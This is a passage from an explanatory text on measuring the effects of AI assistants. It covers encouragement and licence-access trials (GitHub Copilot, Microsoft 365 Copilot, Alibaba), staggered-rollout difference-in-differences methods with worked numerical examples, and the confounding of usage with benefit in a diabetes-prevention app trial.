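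Regional release dates can also mislead as an instrument. Change.org's writing tool reached the United States, Britain and Canada eleven weeks before Australia. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* reports that detected AI use was similar in Australia and the other countries before the release, which supports the comparison. The researchers also expected people in all four countries to keep using outside tools such as ChatGPT at similar rates. But if some petitioners switched from ChatGPT to the built-in tool, the release changed which AI they used more than whether they used any. Researchers could still estimate the effect of access, but dividing it by use of the built-in tool would not give the effect of writing with AI.

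### The tone of a conversation

Researchers can randomly assign people to a polite or a rude chatbot, but they can't assign the conversation that follows. Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, imagine a therapist and an internet troll who both get the rude chatbot. The therapist calms it down, while the troll insults it and the exchange escalates. Comparing people by how rude their conversations became would therefore partly compare trolls with therapists.

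Using the random assignment as an instrument for rudeness doesn't necessarily solve this. Suppose the rude chatbot makes the troll's conversation 6 points ruder than the polite one would have, while the therapist responds to rudeness so patiently that her conversation is 2 points more civil. Suppose also that each point of rudeness lowers the therapist's trust in democratic institutions by 3 points and has no effect on the troll's.

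In a population split equally between the two types, the rude chatbot raises average rudeness by (6 − 2) / 2 = 2 points. It raises average trust by (0 + 6) / 2 = 3 points, because the therapists have gentler conversations. Dividing 3 by 2 gives an estimate that each point of rudeness increases trust by 1.5 points, but rudeness actually reduces the therapists' trust and has no effect on the other group's.

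The exclusion restriction is doubtful here too, since telling a chatbot to be rude may also make its replies shorter or less informative. The experiment still validly estimates the effect of assigning people to the rude chatbot instead of the polite one. To study individual messages, researchers could randomise the chatbot's tone at every turn, so that the tone of its next message doesn't depend on how the person has behaved so far.

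## What do trials that randomise access at work show?

An employer can give AI assistant licences to randomly chosen employees and withhold them from the rest, which goes further than encouraging people to use the assistant. If nobody in the control group can use it, the difference in take-up between the groups is the share of licence-holders who use it. A shortage of licences sometimes makes this design easy to justify. When Microsoft launched its office assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, each firm could buy at most 300 licences, so most employees had to go without anyway.

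Many people given a licence still don't use the tool, so the effect of access differs from the effect of use. Three sets of trials have estimated both effects. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, analysed trials of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, studied Microsoft 365 Copilot, and *Generative AI in Action* reports the Alibaba trial. Brackets in the table show 95% confidence intervals.

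| | GitHub Copilot | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Alibaba's assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4,867 developers at three companies | 7,137 office workers at 66 firms | 5,940 customer-service agents |
| How long controls went without | Eight months, five months, or up to six weeks | About six months | Four weeks |
| Take-up with access | 44% at Microsoft and 62% at Accenture by the end | 41% of weeks, on average | 29% of an agent's daily chats, on average |
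| What counts as use | Having ever adopted it | Using it in at least half of weeks | Share of chats in which the agent used a suggestion |
| Outcome | Pull requests | Weekly hours on email | Time to identify the customer's problem |
| Effect of access | +4.7% (−2.3% to +11.6%), without the third company | −1.3 (−1.7 to −0.9) | −7.9% (−10.0% to −5.7%) |
| Effect of use | +26.1% (+5.9% to +46.3%) | −3.6 (−4.4 to −2.7) | −27.6% (−33.8% to −20.8%) |

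A company that buys licences for everyone needs to know the effect of access. The effect of use matters more if the company pays only for use or takes licences back from people who don't use them. Cui and colleagues suggest that the effect of use may be a better guide to future effects, because more developers now use coding assistants. But this assumes that people who adopt late benefit as much as those who adopted during the trial.

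### GitHub Copilot

The version of GitHub Copilot in these trials, from 2022 and 2023, suggested code as developers typed. Microsoft and the consulting company Accenture each withheld it from a randomly chosen control group. The third company, an anonymous electronics manufacturer, gave it to all its teams in random order within six weeks.

Microsoft emailed developers about their access, and only 8.5% signed up in the first two weeks. Two reminders in February 2023 raised this to 42.5%. By then developers in the control group were asking for Copilot too, and Microsoft ended the trial early, in April, soon after a large difference in take-up had appeared. Accenture also offered training and asked managers to promote the tool, and take-up passed 60% within two months.

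At these two companies, the estimated effects of access and of use on pull requests are both too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The estimate for use is 20.2%, with a standard error of 14.4. The 26.1% in the table comes from a different calculation, which adds the third company and later weeks, and gives more weight to weeks when take-up differed more between the groups. The weighting is reasonable, because weeks with almost no difference in take-up contain almost no information about Copilot, but the conclusion depends on it. Without it, the estimate is 18.7% with a standard error of 15.1, which is also too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

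The number of developers also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The electronics manufacturer supplied 62% of them, but the period when only some of its teams had access was so short that its result counts for only about 6% of the combined estimate. That estimate also leaves out an earlier trial at Accenture, which the company abandoned after laying off 42% of the participants. The trial's records of who used Copilot are incomplete, but including it would lower the combined estimate from 26% to 21%.

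At Microsoft, 81.6% of developers with below-median tenure had adopted Copilot by early 2024, compared with 72.1% of the others. Developers who had produced fewer pull requests before the trial were more likely to adopt it at first, but slightly less likely by the end. Comparing users with non-users would therefore have tended to understate Copilot's benefit early in the trial and overstate it late in the trial.

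An employer without a control group might instead use difference-in-differences to compare adopters with non-adopters. Cui and colleagues made this comparison too. The table shows estimated changes in pull requests, with standard errors in brackets.

| | Comparison of adopters | Randomised estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | +7.6% (2.5) | +27.4% (12.9) |
| Accenture | +52.7% (9.5) | +17.9% (18.7) |
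| Electronics manufacturer | +1.7% (2.5) | +54.0% (42.6) |
| Combined | +6.2% (1.7) | +26.1% (10.3) |

The comparison of adopters gave a lower estimate than the randomised one at Microsoft and a higher one at Accenture, so no single correction would have fixed both. But the randomised estimates are so noisy that chance could explain much of the disagreement. With a statistical model designed for counts, the comparison at Accenture gave 22.5%, much closer to the randomised estimate. The two methods may also measure effects on different developers, since the randomised estimate covers only compliers.

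### Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot summarises emails and meetings and drafts text inside the programs that office workers already use. More than 90% of workers with a licence tried it, but average use ranged from 6% of weeks at one firm to 75% at another. The table shows the estimated effects of having a licence and of using Copilot in at least half of weeks.

| Outcome | Average before the trial | Effect of access | Effect of regular use |
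|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly hours on email | 11.7 | −1.3 | −3.6 |
| Weekly hours in Teams meetings | 5.2 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| Hours from starting a document to finishing it | 187 | −5 | −10 |
| The same, for documents with several authors | 288 | −42 | −73 |
| Documents completed per week | 0.76 | +0.03 | +0.07 |

Only the effects on email and on documents with several authors are statistically significant. Dillon and colleagues suggest that workers can change how they handle email on their own but need their colleagues' agreement to shorten meetings.

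As in the Columbia Business School experiment, the result depends on how use is defined. If trying Copilot once counted as use, the take-up difference would be around 90 percentage points and the effect of use about 1.4 hours. The 3.6-hour figure is right for regular users only if occasional use saves no time.

How the researchers measured email time matters even more. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report on the same trial, when it had 56 firms, counted the minutes workers spent reading emails. By that measure, having access to Copilot saved 12 minutes a week and using it saved 31. The later report measures time in email sessions, which continue as long as the worker opens another email within 15 minutes. A session can therefore include writing replies or doing anything else between emails. Workers with Copilot grouped their email into fewer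 sessions, so some of the 1.3 hours may reflect a change in when they opened emails rather than time saved.

Workers who used Copilot more had different work habits beforehand. Among otherwise similar workers, those who read 100 more emails a week used it in a smaller share of weeks, by 2 to 3 percentage points, and those who spent more time in meetings used it more. Comparing users with non-users would therefore tend to exaggerate the time saved on email and make Copilot appear to lengthen meetings. The comparison would also partly reflect differences between firms, because a worker's firm predicted her use better than her previous work habits did.

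The trial provides little evidence about effects on co-workers. For the median participant, only 12% of close colleagues had licences. Dillon and colleagues divided participants at this median and found no significant difference in Copilot's effects between the two halves. Even in the upper half, an average of 37% of close colleagues had licences, so the trial can't show what would happen if a whole team had Copilot. The researchers also didn't measure how a licence affected the holder's colleagues.

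### Did better-rated agents at Alibaba use the assistant less?

Alibaba's assistant suggested a diagnosis of each customer's problem and a solution, which agents could send, edit or ignore. In early 2024 the company gave it to 2,895 randomly chosen agents, all with less than a year's experience, and withheld it from 3,045 others. About 18% of agents with access never used a suggestion, while 6% used one in every chat.

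Use here means the proportion of an agent's chats in which she uses the assistant, so the estimated effect of use is the effect of going from using it in none of her chats to using it in all of them. Access raised the average proportion by only 25 percentage points. The estimate therefore assumes that the assistant would help as much in the remaining chats as in those where agents chose to use it.

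Access raised customers' ratings by 0.04 on a scale from 1 to 5, and the estimated effect of use was 0.18. As the researchers suspected, better-rated agents used the assistant less. The table divides agents with access into fifths by their average rating before the trial.

| Agents | Rating before the trial | Share of chats with the assistant | Rating during the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest-rated fifth | 2.18 | 39% | 2.98 |
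| Second fifth | 2.88 | 25% | 3.15 |
| Middle fifth | 3.27 | 22% | 3.41 |
| Fourth fifth | 3.64 | 18% | 3.67 |
| Highest-rated fifth | 4.01 | 18% | 3.85 |

These figures show roughly how far off a user comparison would have been. If each fifth handled the same number of rated chats, chats with the assistant would come from agents whose earlier ratings averaged 3.01, and other chats from agents whose earlier ratings averaged 3.26. This gap of 0.25 is larger than the estimated benefit of 0.18, so the assistant would appear to lower ratings.

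The true bias may be smaller, because some agents were probably in the lowest fifth only because of a bad month. Repeating the calculation with ratings from the trial itself gives a gap of 0.12, which would still hide about two thirds of the benefit.

Regression to the mean is a more serious problem for another of the trial's findings. *Generative AI in Action* reports that access raised ratings by 0.81 in the lowest-rated fifth of agents and lowered them by 0.28 in the highest. Even without an assistant, low ratings tend to rise and high ratings tend to fall. The regressions adjust for each agent and each day, but the published tables list no adjustment that lets ratings in each fifth change differently over time. Without one, the analysis compares the lowest-rated agents with control agents of every level, so it would count a rise that would have happened anyway as a benefit of the assistant.

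The size of the estimates supports this concern. They imply that using the assistant in every chat would raise the lowest fifth's ratings by 2.1 points, from 2.2 to 4.3, above the best agents' average. Comparing each fifth with control agents from the same fifth would solve the problem.

The researchers also checked whether access affected agents who never used a suggestion, since such an effect would violate the exclusion restriction. They found no significant effects. The estimate for the time these agents took to identify problems was close to zero, which is reassuring. The estimate for their ratings was +0.039 (standard error 0.030), almost the same as the effect of access on all agents. This could be chance, but the check can't establish that ratings improved only through recorded use.

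Agents chose which chats to use the assistant for, and their own accounts of this were unreliable. In a survey five months later, 67% said they tended to follow it when they were busy, but the trial's usage records show that agents used it slightly less when they were handling more chats at once.

### Limits of these trials

The firms in these trials chose to take part. Microsoft's marketing team recruited large firms that wanted early access to Microsoft 365 Copilot, and the firms selected the workers for the trial. According to the earlier report by Dillon and colleagues, most firms left out their highest-priority workers, who would have had only a 50% chance of getting a licence. If those workers had the most to gain, the trial would understate the benefit of giving licences to the people a firm would normally choose.

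Workers in the control group may also have used other AI tools. Microsoft's trial of GitHub Copilot began before ChatGPT existed, but most participants in the Microsoft 365 Copilot trial could use ChatGPT or something similar, so that trial measures what Microsoft 365 Copilot added to the tools workers already had.

Most of the outcomes are counts of activity, which can rise without people producing anything more useful. At Accenture, developers who adopted GitHub Copilot compiled their code 92% more often, but their success rate fell by 17%, which may mean they were accepting suggestions and then checking for errors. At Microsoft, the approval rate for pull requests was about 10% higher, which is some evidence that quality didn't fall. The Microsoft 365 Copilot researchers could not see the content of any work, so they don't know whether it got better or worse, or what workers did with the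 time they saved.

Alibaba recorded whether customers came back with the same problem within three days, which is closer to a result they care about. Customers came back after 38% of chats, and neither access to the assistant nor use of it had a detectable effect on this rate. Agents worked faster and got slightly better ratings, but the assistant gave them no new powers to solve problems, such as approving refunds that the rules did not allow.

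All three sets of trials tested tools that are now outdated. The GitHub Copilot of 2022 and 2023 completed code that a developer was already writing, whereas the command-line agents that Microsoft's engineers were adopting by 2026 can carry out whole tasks. The 26% estimate could be far too low for such agents. It could also measure the wrong thing, since an agent can produce many pull requests that someone still has to review.

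## What can a staggered rollout show?

Organisations that buy an AI assistant for everyone often release it to different teams, branches or people on different dates. During this staggered rollout, the people still waiting can serve as a control group, even if nobody planned an experiment.

The usual method, used in the study of AI scribes at five health systems, is difference-in-differences, which compares groups' changes over time. Suppose one support team gets an assistant at the start of March and another is still waiting for one. The table shows how many requests each team closes per day.

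| | February | March | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team with the assistant from March | 40 | 50 | +10 |
| Team still waiting | 30 | 34 | +4 |
| Difference | 10 | 16 | +6 |

In March, the first team closed 16 more requests a day than the waiting team, but it was already 10 ahead in February. Its own daily total rose by 10 between the two months, but the waiting team's also rose by 4, perhaps because the requests were easier. Subtracting the waiting team's increase from the first team's accounts for both the earlier lead and the change between months, and leaves an effect of 6 requests a day for the assistant.

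### Parallel trends

The estimate of 6 is correct only if the first team would also have improved by 4 without the assistant. Economists call this assumption parallel trends. The teams can start at different levels, but without the assistant their results must change by the same amount. *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods* (Callaway and Sant'Anna, 2018) calls the assumption "fundamentally untestable", because nobody can observe how the first team would have done in March without the assistant.

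Analysts can at least check whether the teams' trends were parallel before the release. If the first team's lead had been growing by 2 requests a month all winter, about 2 of the 6 would probably have appeared anyway.

Passing this test doesn't prove that the trends would have stayed parallel. If the first team also got a better manager in March, the earlier months would still show parallel trends, but the estimate would be wrong.

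The test can also miss a trend that already existed. *Beyond the Illusion of Power* (2026) reports simulations in which the two groups drifted apart by 0.05 standard deviations per period. With a sample size of 1,000, the test detected the drift only 63% of the time. Over six periods, this drift adds up to 0.3 standard deviations, more than the advice emails in Chile added to exam grades. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) describes similar simulations by the economist Jonathan Roth, based on papers from three leading economics journals. Trends that the usual tests would detect only half the time often produced a bias at least as large as the estimated effect.

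Relying on the test can even increase the bias. Suppose the first team really is improving faster, but has an unlucky February. Its trend up to February then looks flat, so the data pass the test. But February is also the baseline for measuring the change in March, so the unlucky month makes that change look bigger. Roth's *Should We Adjust for the Test for Pre-trends in Difference-in-Difference Designs?* (2018) shows that studies that pass the test can be more biased than the average study, unless the trends really are parallel, in which case the estimate stays unbiased.

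### Who chose the dates?

Since the data can't settle whether trends would have been parallel, it matters a great deal why some people got the assistant before others.

In a stepped-wedge trial, every group starts without the assistant, and researchers switch the groups to it in random order until all of them have it. The Wisconsin trial of AI scribes and the electronics manufacturer's part of the GitHub Copilot trials both used this design. Employers may accept it more readily than a permanent control group because every group eventually gets the assistant. If there are only a few groups, chance differences between the early and late ones can be large. Analysts also have to compare groups on the same dates. Most observations with the assistant come from late in the trial, so a quiet final month would otherwise look like an effect of the assistant.

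More often, administrators set the dates. If a manager gives the assistant to her strongest team first, difference-in-differences removes the team's existing lead but not any difference in how fast teams are improving. A team that is eager to go first may be improving in other ways too. Managers may also start with the teams they expect to benefit most. Then even an unbiased estimate for the early teams would be too high for the later ones.

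Engagement selection bias returns when users choose their own adoption dates. Quispe and Xu worried that some developers install Claude Code because they are starting a new project. Using later adopters as controls doesn't remove this bias, because those developers haven't started their projects yet.

### How positive effects can produce a negative estimate

With many groups and dates, analysts have traditionally fitted a single regression:

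result = team effect + period effect + β × (has the assistant)

The team effects account for stable differences between teams, and the period effects account for changes that affect every team. The last bracket is 1 for a team that has the assistant in that period and 0 otherwise, so β is meant to estimate the assistant's average effect. That estimate can be badly wrong even when the teams' trends are perfectly parallel.

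Suppose two teams would each close 10 requests a day in every period without the assistant. The early team gets it in period 2 and gains 1 request, then gains 4 in period 3 as its members learn to use it. The late team gets it in period 3 and gains 1.

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early team | 10 | 11 | 14 |
| Late team | 10 | 10 | 11 |

The three gains are 1, 4 and 1, which average 2, but the regression returns −0.5.

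In this example, β is the average of two difference-in-differences estimates. From period 1 to period 2, the early team improves by 1 and the late team by 0, which gives the correct answer of 1. From period 2 to period 3, the late team starts using the assistant, so the regression uses the early team as the control group. The late team improves by 1 and the early team by 3, which gives 1 − 3 = −2. β is therefore the average of 1 and −2, which is −0.5.

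*Revisiting Event Study Designs* (Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess, 2021) calls the second kind of comparison "forbidden" and shows that, for two teams and three periods, β equals the early team's gain in its first period with the assistant, plus half the late team's gain, minus half the early team's gain in its second period. The more the early team's gain grows, the lower β is. If its gain had stayed at 1, the regression would have correctly returned 1.

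Randomizing the rollout dates does not solve this problem. If the other team had gone first and its gain had grown in the same way, the regression would still have returned −0.5. Gains from AI assistants are quite likely to grow, because users get more skilled and companies update the models.

### Three repairs

The remedy is to use only teams without the assistant as controls. Period 3 has no such team, so suppose a third team never gets the assistant and closes 10 requests a day throughout. Even with this team included, the usual regression estimates a gain of 1, half the true average, because it gives no weight to the early team's gain of 4.

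Callaway and Sant'Anna estimate a separate effect for each group of teams that started together, in each period. They take the group's change since the last period before it started and subtract the change among teams without the assistant. For the early team in period 3, this is (14 − 10) − (10 − 10) = 4. The other two effects are 1 each, and the analyst can average all three to get 2.

The controls can be teams that never get the assistant or teams that haven't got it yet. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025), a study of open-source software projects that adopted the AI code editor Cursor, uses the second kind. Projects that adopt later may resemble the early adopters more than projects that never adopt do.

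*Estimating Dynamic Treatment Effects in Event Studies with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (Sun and Abraham, 2018) keeps the regression but estimates a separate effect for each starting group in each period since it started. It then averages these effects across groups, weighted by group size. In the example, the average effect is 1 in the first period of use and 4 in the second, so the analyst can see that it grows.

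Borusyak and colleagues estimate the team and period effects using only observations of teams without the assistant. They use those effects to predict each team's results without it, which here are always 10, and subtract the predictions from the actual results. The gains are again 1, 4 and 1.

The three methods agree in this simple example, but they can differ in precision. When Borusyak and colleagues studied how Americans spent tax rebates, Sun and Abraham's method gave confidence intervals 2 to 3.5 times as long as those from their own method, because it used less of the data from before the rebates. Avoiding forbidden comparisons also mattered, since their estimate of how much households spent was about half the size of the standard estimates.

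None of these methods can make up for a missing control group. Without the third team, everyone has the assistant in period 3, so the data cannot show how much of the early team's 14 the assistant caused. Borusyak and colleagues prove a general version of this limit. If everyone eventually gets the assistant, and the last team starts three months after the first, parallel trends can identify effects only for the first three months of use. The usual regression may still give an estimate for month six, but that estimate depends on assuming that the assistant affects early and late teams equally.

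The repairs don't remove selection bias either. All three still assume parallel trends, and that assumption fails if people adopted the assistant because they were about to get busy.

### Customer-support agents

The best-known staggered rollout of an AI assistant was at a large American business-software company. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 of its customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines. The assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, suggested replies during text chats, and agents could use, edit or ignore them.

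Managers set the access dates within tight limits. Each agent first had to attend a three-hour training session, and only two people ran these sessions, alongside their other work. Managers tried to send members of the same team to different sessions so that customers wouldn't have to wait. The average share of a team with access rose from 5% in October 2020 to 70% in January 2021. The company also capped the number of agents who could have the assistant, and about two thirds of those in the study never got it.

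Agents with the assistant resolved 2.5 problems an hour, compared with 1.7 for agents who never had it. But the agents who got the assistant were already resolving 2.0 an hour beforehand, so 0.3 of the 0.8 gap predated the assistant. Part of the remaining 0.5 came from experience. Agents without the assistant improved from about 1.8 problems an hour when new to about 2.5 after eight to ten months. After adjusting for the month, the agent and the agent's time in the job, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that the assistant added 0.30 problems an hour, or 15%.

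Newer agents gained the most. Agents with less than a month in the job resolved 0.7 more problems an hour, while those with more than a year's experience showed no gain. With the assistant, agents were resolving 2.5 problems an hour after two months.

The pattern was similar for skill, which the researchers measured by ranking agents on speed, resolution rate and customer satisfaction. The lowest-ranked fifth resolved 36% more problems per hour. The highest-ranked fifth had no detectable gain on that measure, and their resolution rate and customer satisfaction fell slightly. Regression to the mean could produce such a pattern, as it may have at Alibaba. However, the researchers averaged the rankings over three months, so one bad month matters less. They also found that even the best third of agents resolved more problems after getting the assistant.

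The usual regression and the newer methods gave similar results here. The gain appeared in the first month, grew slightly in the second and then held steady, so there was little growth to distort the comparison. The regression also relied less on forbidden comparisons because a large group never got the assistant.

It is harder to check whether managers favoured agents who were about to improve. Brynjolfsson and colleagues instrumented each agent's access date with the date when anyone in the same team, office and employer first got access. This removes the effect of managers' choices between members of a team, but not of their choices between teams. The estimated gain rose from 0.30 to 0.55 problems an hour, so there is no sign that favouritism within teams had inflated the original estimate.

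The company had also run a small randomised pilot with about 50 agents in August 2020, and its results were similar. But the researchers had no record of who was in the control group, so they compared the agents given the assistant with all the others who didn't have it. Although the pilot assigned access at random, this comparison is less reliable than one with the original control group would have been.

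### A company that halved its usage target

A rollout can also change the rules for using an assistant. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied a Chinese medical-device company that ordered about 5,000 employees to send its internal assistant at least 200 queries a month. Those who repeatedly fell short faced a fine. Many employees sent exactly 200, often in a rush at the end of the month, and 31% of queries were repeated, personal or off-task.

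In July 2025, headquarters cut the target to 100. It told the branches in a memo instead of a formal notice, and local human resources teams interpreted the memo differently. Of the 42 branches in the study, 19 switched at once, 8 switched between August and December, and 15 kept enforcing the old target all year.

| Outcome per employee per month | Effect of the lower target |
|---|---|
| All queries | −28.7 (about 30%) |
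| Repeated, personal or off-task queries | −26.0 |
| Other queries | −2.7 (not statistically significant) |
| Sales, for sales staff only | +7% |

The queries that employees stopped sending were mostly ones they had sent to meet the target. Employees may have sold more because they had more time or because they used the assistant for better purposes, but the data do not show which. The study also does not show how much they would have sold with no assistant.

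Administrators set these dates too, but apparently by accident, so selection is less of a worry than if branches had applied to go first. Gong and colleagues found no significant differences between branches that switched and those that didn't, but this is weak reassurance. Before the change, employees in branches that later switched averaged 88 queries a month, compared with 67 in the others, and with only 42 branches, chance could explain even a gap that large. A branch whose human resources team acts on a memo at once may also be better run.

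The trends looked parallel before the switch, but this test had little data because most of the branches that switched had spent only three months under the old target. The effect on queries is still convincing. When the researchers shuffled the switching dates among branches 1,000 times, the shuffled dates rarely produced effects as large as the real ones. The sales result also passed this check and changed little when any single branch was dropped, but it comes from only eight branches.

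### 100,000 developers who chose their own dates

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub as they adopted three generations of AI coding tools. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types. Interactive agents, such as Claude Code, edit files while the developer supervises. Autonomous agents, such as OpenAI's Codex, can complete a whole task and submit the result for review.

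Developers picked their own starting dates, often during a busy spell, so the researchers matched each adopter with a developer of similar recent activity who had submitted a pull request on the same date one year earlier. They avoided controls from the same year because they might have been using AI privately, and those who weren't might have been losing interest in coding.

Ordinary difference-in-differences removes whatever affects everyone at the time, but a control from 2024 can't account for other changes in 2025. If developers' activity would have grown faster in 2025 than in 2024 for reasons unrelated to AI, the estimated effect of AI would include that extra growth.

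The table shows the estimated changes 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. The figures for autonomous agents include only work that the agents themselves submitted.

| | Lines of code | Commits | Pull requests | Software releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | +228% | +36% | +11% | +10% |
| Interactive agents | +741% | +109% | +65% | +20% |
| Autonomous agents | +658% | +34% | +72% | Not measured |

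The effects shrink as the outcome gets closer to finished software. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the work that people still have to do, such as reviewing code and deciding what to release. The number of new apps rose in four app marketplaces, but total use of them did not.

The percentages give every developer equal weight, regardless of usual output. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average increase is 55%, but their combined output rises by only 11%. With interactive agents, commits rose by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active.

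The researchers applied the same method to two tools without AI to find out how much of the increase came from busy spells. Developers who started using Docker, which packages software so that it runs on any machine, made about five times as many commits as usual in the first full week, but the increase settled at 23%. For GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, it settled at 14%, which the researchers treat as no lasting effect. A bias of 14 or 23 points would explain little of the 109% increase for interactive agents, but it could explain much of the 36% increase for autocomplete. But the bias could be larger for agents if developers tend to adopt them for unusually big projects.

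Demirer and colleagues also say their autocomplete result is consistent with the 26% from the randomised trials of GitHub Copilot. But 26% was the effect on pull requests, for which their own estimate is 11%. The trials' margin of error is wide enough to include both 11% and 36%, so the trials are a weak test of the method.

### Anticipation, spillovers and model updates

Difference-in-differences also assumes that people don't change their behaviour before they get the assistant. If the support team in the first example knew the assistant was coming in March, it might have put off difficult requests and closed 38 a day in February instead of 40. The estimate would then rise from 6 to 8 without any extra benefit. Borusyak and colleagues suggest moving the start date back to when people could first have reacted, such as the day of the announcement.

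A recorded adoption date can also be later than the real one. For Claude Code, Demirer and colleagues used the first time a developer publicly saved a configuration file for it. If a developer had already used it privately for a month, some of the benefit would count as her normal output, and the effect would look smaller. The flat trends before the recorded date suggest this was not a large problem.

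Spillovers can also shrink the estimate, as they can in an encouragement design. At the software company, agents with and without the assistant worked in the same teams and could have shared good replies. If they did, we would expect the team-based instrument to give a larger estimate, which it does. But using that instrument barely changed the estimates for chat length or the number of chats per hour, so spillovers probably don't explain the whole difference. At the medical-device company, many employees in branches that hadn't switched kept sending about 200 queries a month, which suggests that news of the lower target either didn't reach them or didn't affect them.

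Model updates make it hard to tell why an effect grows. A user's sixth month with an assistant may go better than her first because she has learned to use it or because the company has released a better model. Researchers can check this by comparing people who started at different times. Support agents who got access later started with a more recent version but gained about as much in their first month as earlier agents had, which suggests that updates mattered little for these agents.

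Better models seem to have mattered more for Claude Code. Among developers who adopted it within three weeks of its release, the effect on commits fell, levelled off, and then rose sharply when Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Early users of GitHub Copilot's autocomplete, whose model did not change during the study period, showed no such rise. Demirer and colleagues conclude that better models explain most of the growth, although the rise after Opus 4.5 covers only a few weeks.

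## Does more use bring more benefit?

Companies often claim that the people who used their app or assistant most gained the most, which implies that everyone should use it more. Gan, McGillivray and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Engagement With Digital Interventions on Mental Health Outcomes*, found that people who used a digital mental health programme more tended to improve more, with a correlation of 0.24. Differences in use therefore account for about 6% of the variation in improvement.

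All the data came from randomised trials, but only access to a programme was randomised. Participants chose how much to use it, so the correlation isn't necessarily causal. It also leaves out the control groups, because it was calculated only among people who had a programme.

Suppose a randomly chosen half of the invented population gets the assistant. Motivated people use it for an hour a day and the others for ten minutes, and it adds 1 point to each user's score however long they use it. The assistant group averages 66 and the control group 65, so comparing the groups gives the correct effect of 1 point. Within the assistant group, heavy users average 71 and light users 61. This 10-point gap comes from motivation, because the extra 50 minutes a day add nothing, but an analyst might attribute it to heavier use.

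The same problem affects the finding that clinicians who used AI scribes most often saved the most time. In the Coronary Drug Project, even men who took more of their placebo pills lived longer.

### An AI programme to prevent diabetes

*An AI-Powered Lifestyle Intervention vs Human Coaching in the Diabetes Prevention Program* (Mathioudakis, Lalani and Abusamaan, 2025) reports a trial in which differences in use complicate the comparison of two programmes. The researchers randomly referred 368 overweight adults with prediabetes (blood sugar above normal but below the threshold for diabetes) either to an app called Sweetch or to a programme of remote sessions with human coaches. Sweetch learns which messages, sent at which times, get a response from each user, but it has no language model.

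To meet the trial's goal, participants had to keep their HbA1c below 6.5% for a year and do one of three things: lose enough weight, combine a smaller weight loss with regular exercise, or lower their HbA1c by at least 0.2 points. In the AI group 31.7% met the goal, compared with 31.9% in the human-led group. The researchers had decided in advance to call the app "noninferior" if they could rule out a success rate more than 15 points lower, and they could rule out one more than 8.2 points lower. Everyone got a referral to one programme or the other, so the trial can't show how many people would have met the goal without either.

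More people started the AI programme (93.4%) than the human-coached one (82.7%). In *The Outsized Significance of A New Study of AI in Diabetes Prevention*, Shaywitz (2025) concluded from this that the human coaches were slightly more effective with the patients they reached. The table shows the arithmetic behind that conclusion and extends it to people who completed a programme, using completion figures from the systematic review *AI-Driven Lifestyle Interventions for Reducing Diabetes Risk*.

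| Number who met the goal, divided by | AI programme | Human-led programme |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone referred | 58 of 183 (31.7%) | 59 of 185 (31.9%) |
| Everyone who started | 58 of 171 (33.9%) | 59 of 153 (38.6%) |
| Everyone who completed | 58 of 117 (49.6%) | 59 of 93 (63.4%) |

The human coaches look better with each row, although the number of successes stays the same. Only the first row compares randomly assigned groups. The other rows also depend on the assumption that nobody met the goal without starting or completing a programme, which is unlikely because people can lose weight on their own.

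Starting the app took little effort, so the people who started it probably included some who would never have joined weekly coaching sessions. This could distort the comparison. Suppose each person would do equally well after either referral, and each group contains 100 people of the following types.

| Type of person | Number in each group | Number who meet the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Would start either programme | 80 | 30 |
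| Would start only the AI programme | 10 | 1 |
| Would start neither | 10 | 1 |
| Everyone | 100 | 32 |

Dividing by starters gives 32 of 90, or 35.6%, for the AI programme and 32 of 80, or 40%, for the human-led one. The 4.4-point gap is almost as large as the real trial's 4.7, even though neither programme is better for anyone. In the real trial, the human coaches may have done better with the people they reached, but dividing by starters can't show it. The first row of the real results is the relevant one for a clinic deciding where to refer its patients, because a programme's effect includes its ability to get people started.

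*User Engagement and Feature Preferences in an AI-Powered mHealth Intervention* (2026) later compared people within the AI group, dividing 151 of them into thirds by the number of days they opened the app. Compared with those who opened it on 49 days or fewer, those who opened it on more than 175 days had 2.6 times the odds of meeting the goal (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 6.0).

The heavy users had a median age of 65, compared with 52 for the light users, and a lower body mass index at the start. The researchers adjusted for body mass index, HbA1c and exercise, but they could not also adjust for age because too few people met the goal. They acknowledge that heavy users may also have been more motivated, and that early weight loss may have encouraged people to keep opening the app. They counted use over 11 months and measured results in the twelfth, so their count included any extra use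 that followed early weight loss.

Wrist monitors showed no significant link between opening the app and physical activity, one of the main things the app was meant to increase. Heavy use could still have helped people eat better. Days of use are also a poor measure of how much of the intervention people received, because a notification suggesting a walk can prompt someone to take one even if they never open the app.

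### Loneliness and heavy chatbot use

Heavy users sometimes do worse. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the full results of the four-week chatbot experiment mentioned in the first section, which the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran with 981 participants. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice or with a more emotionally engaging voice. They also randomised whether the conversations were personal, non-personal or on any topic the participant liked.

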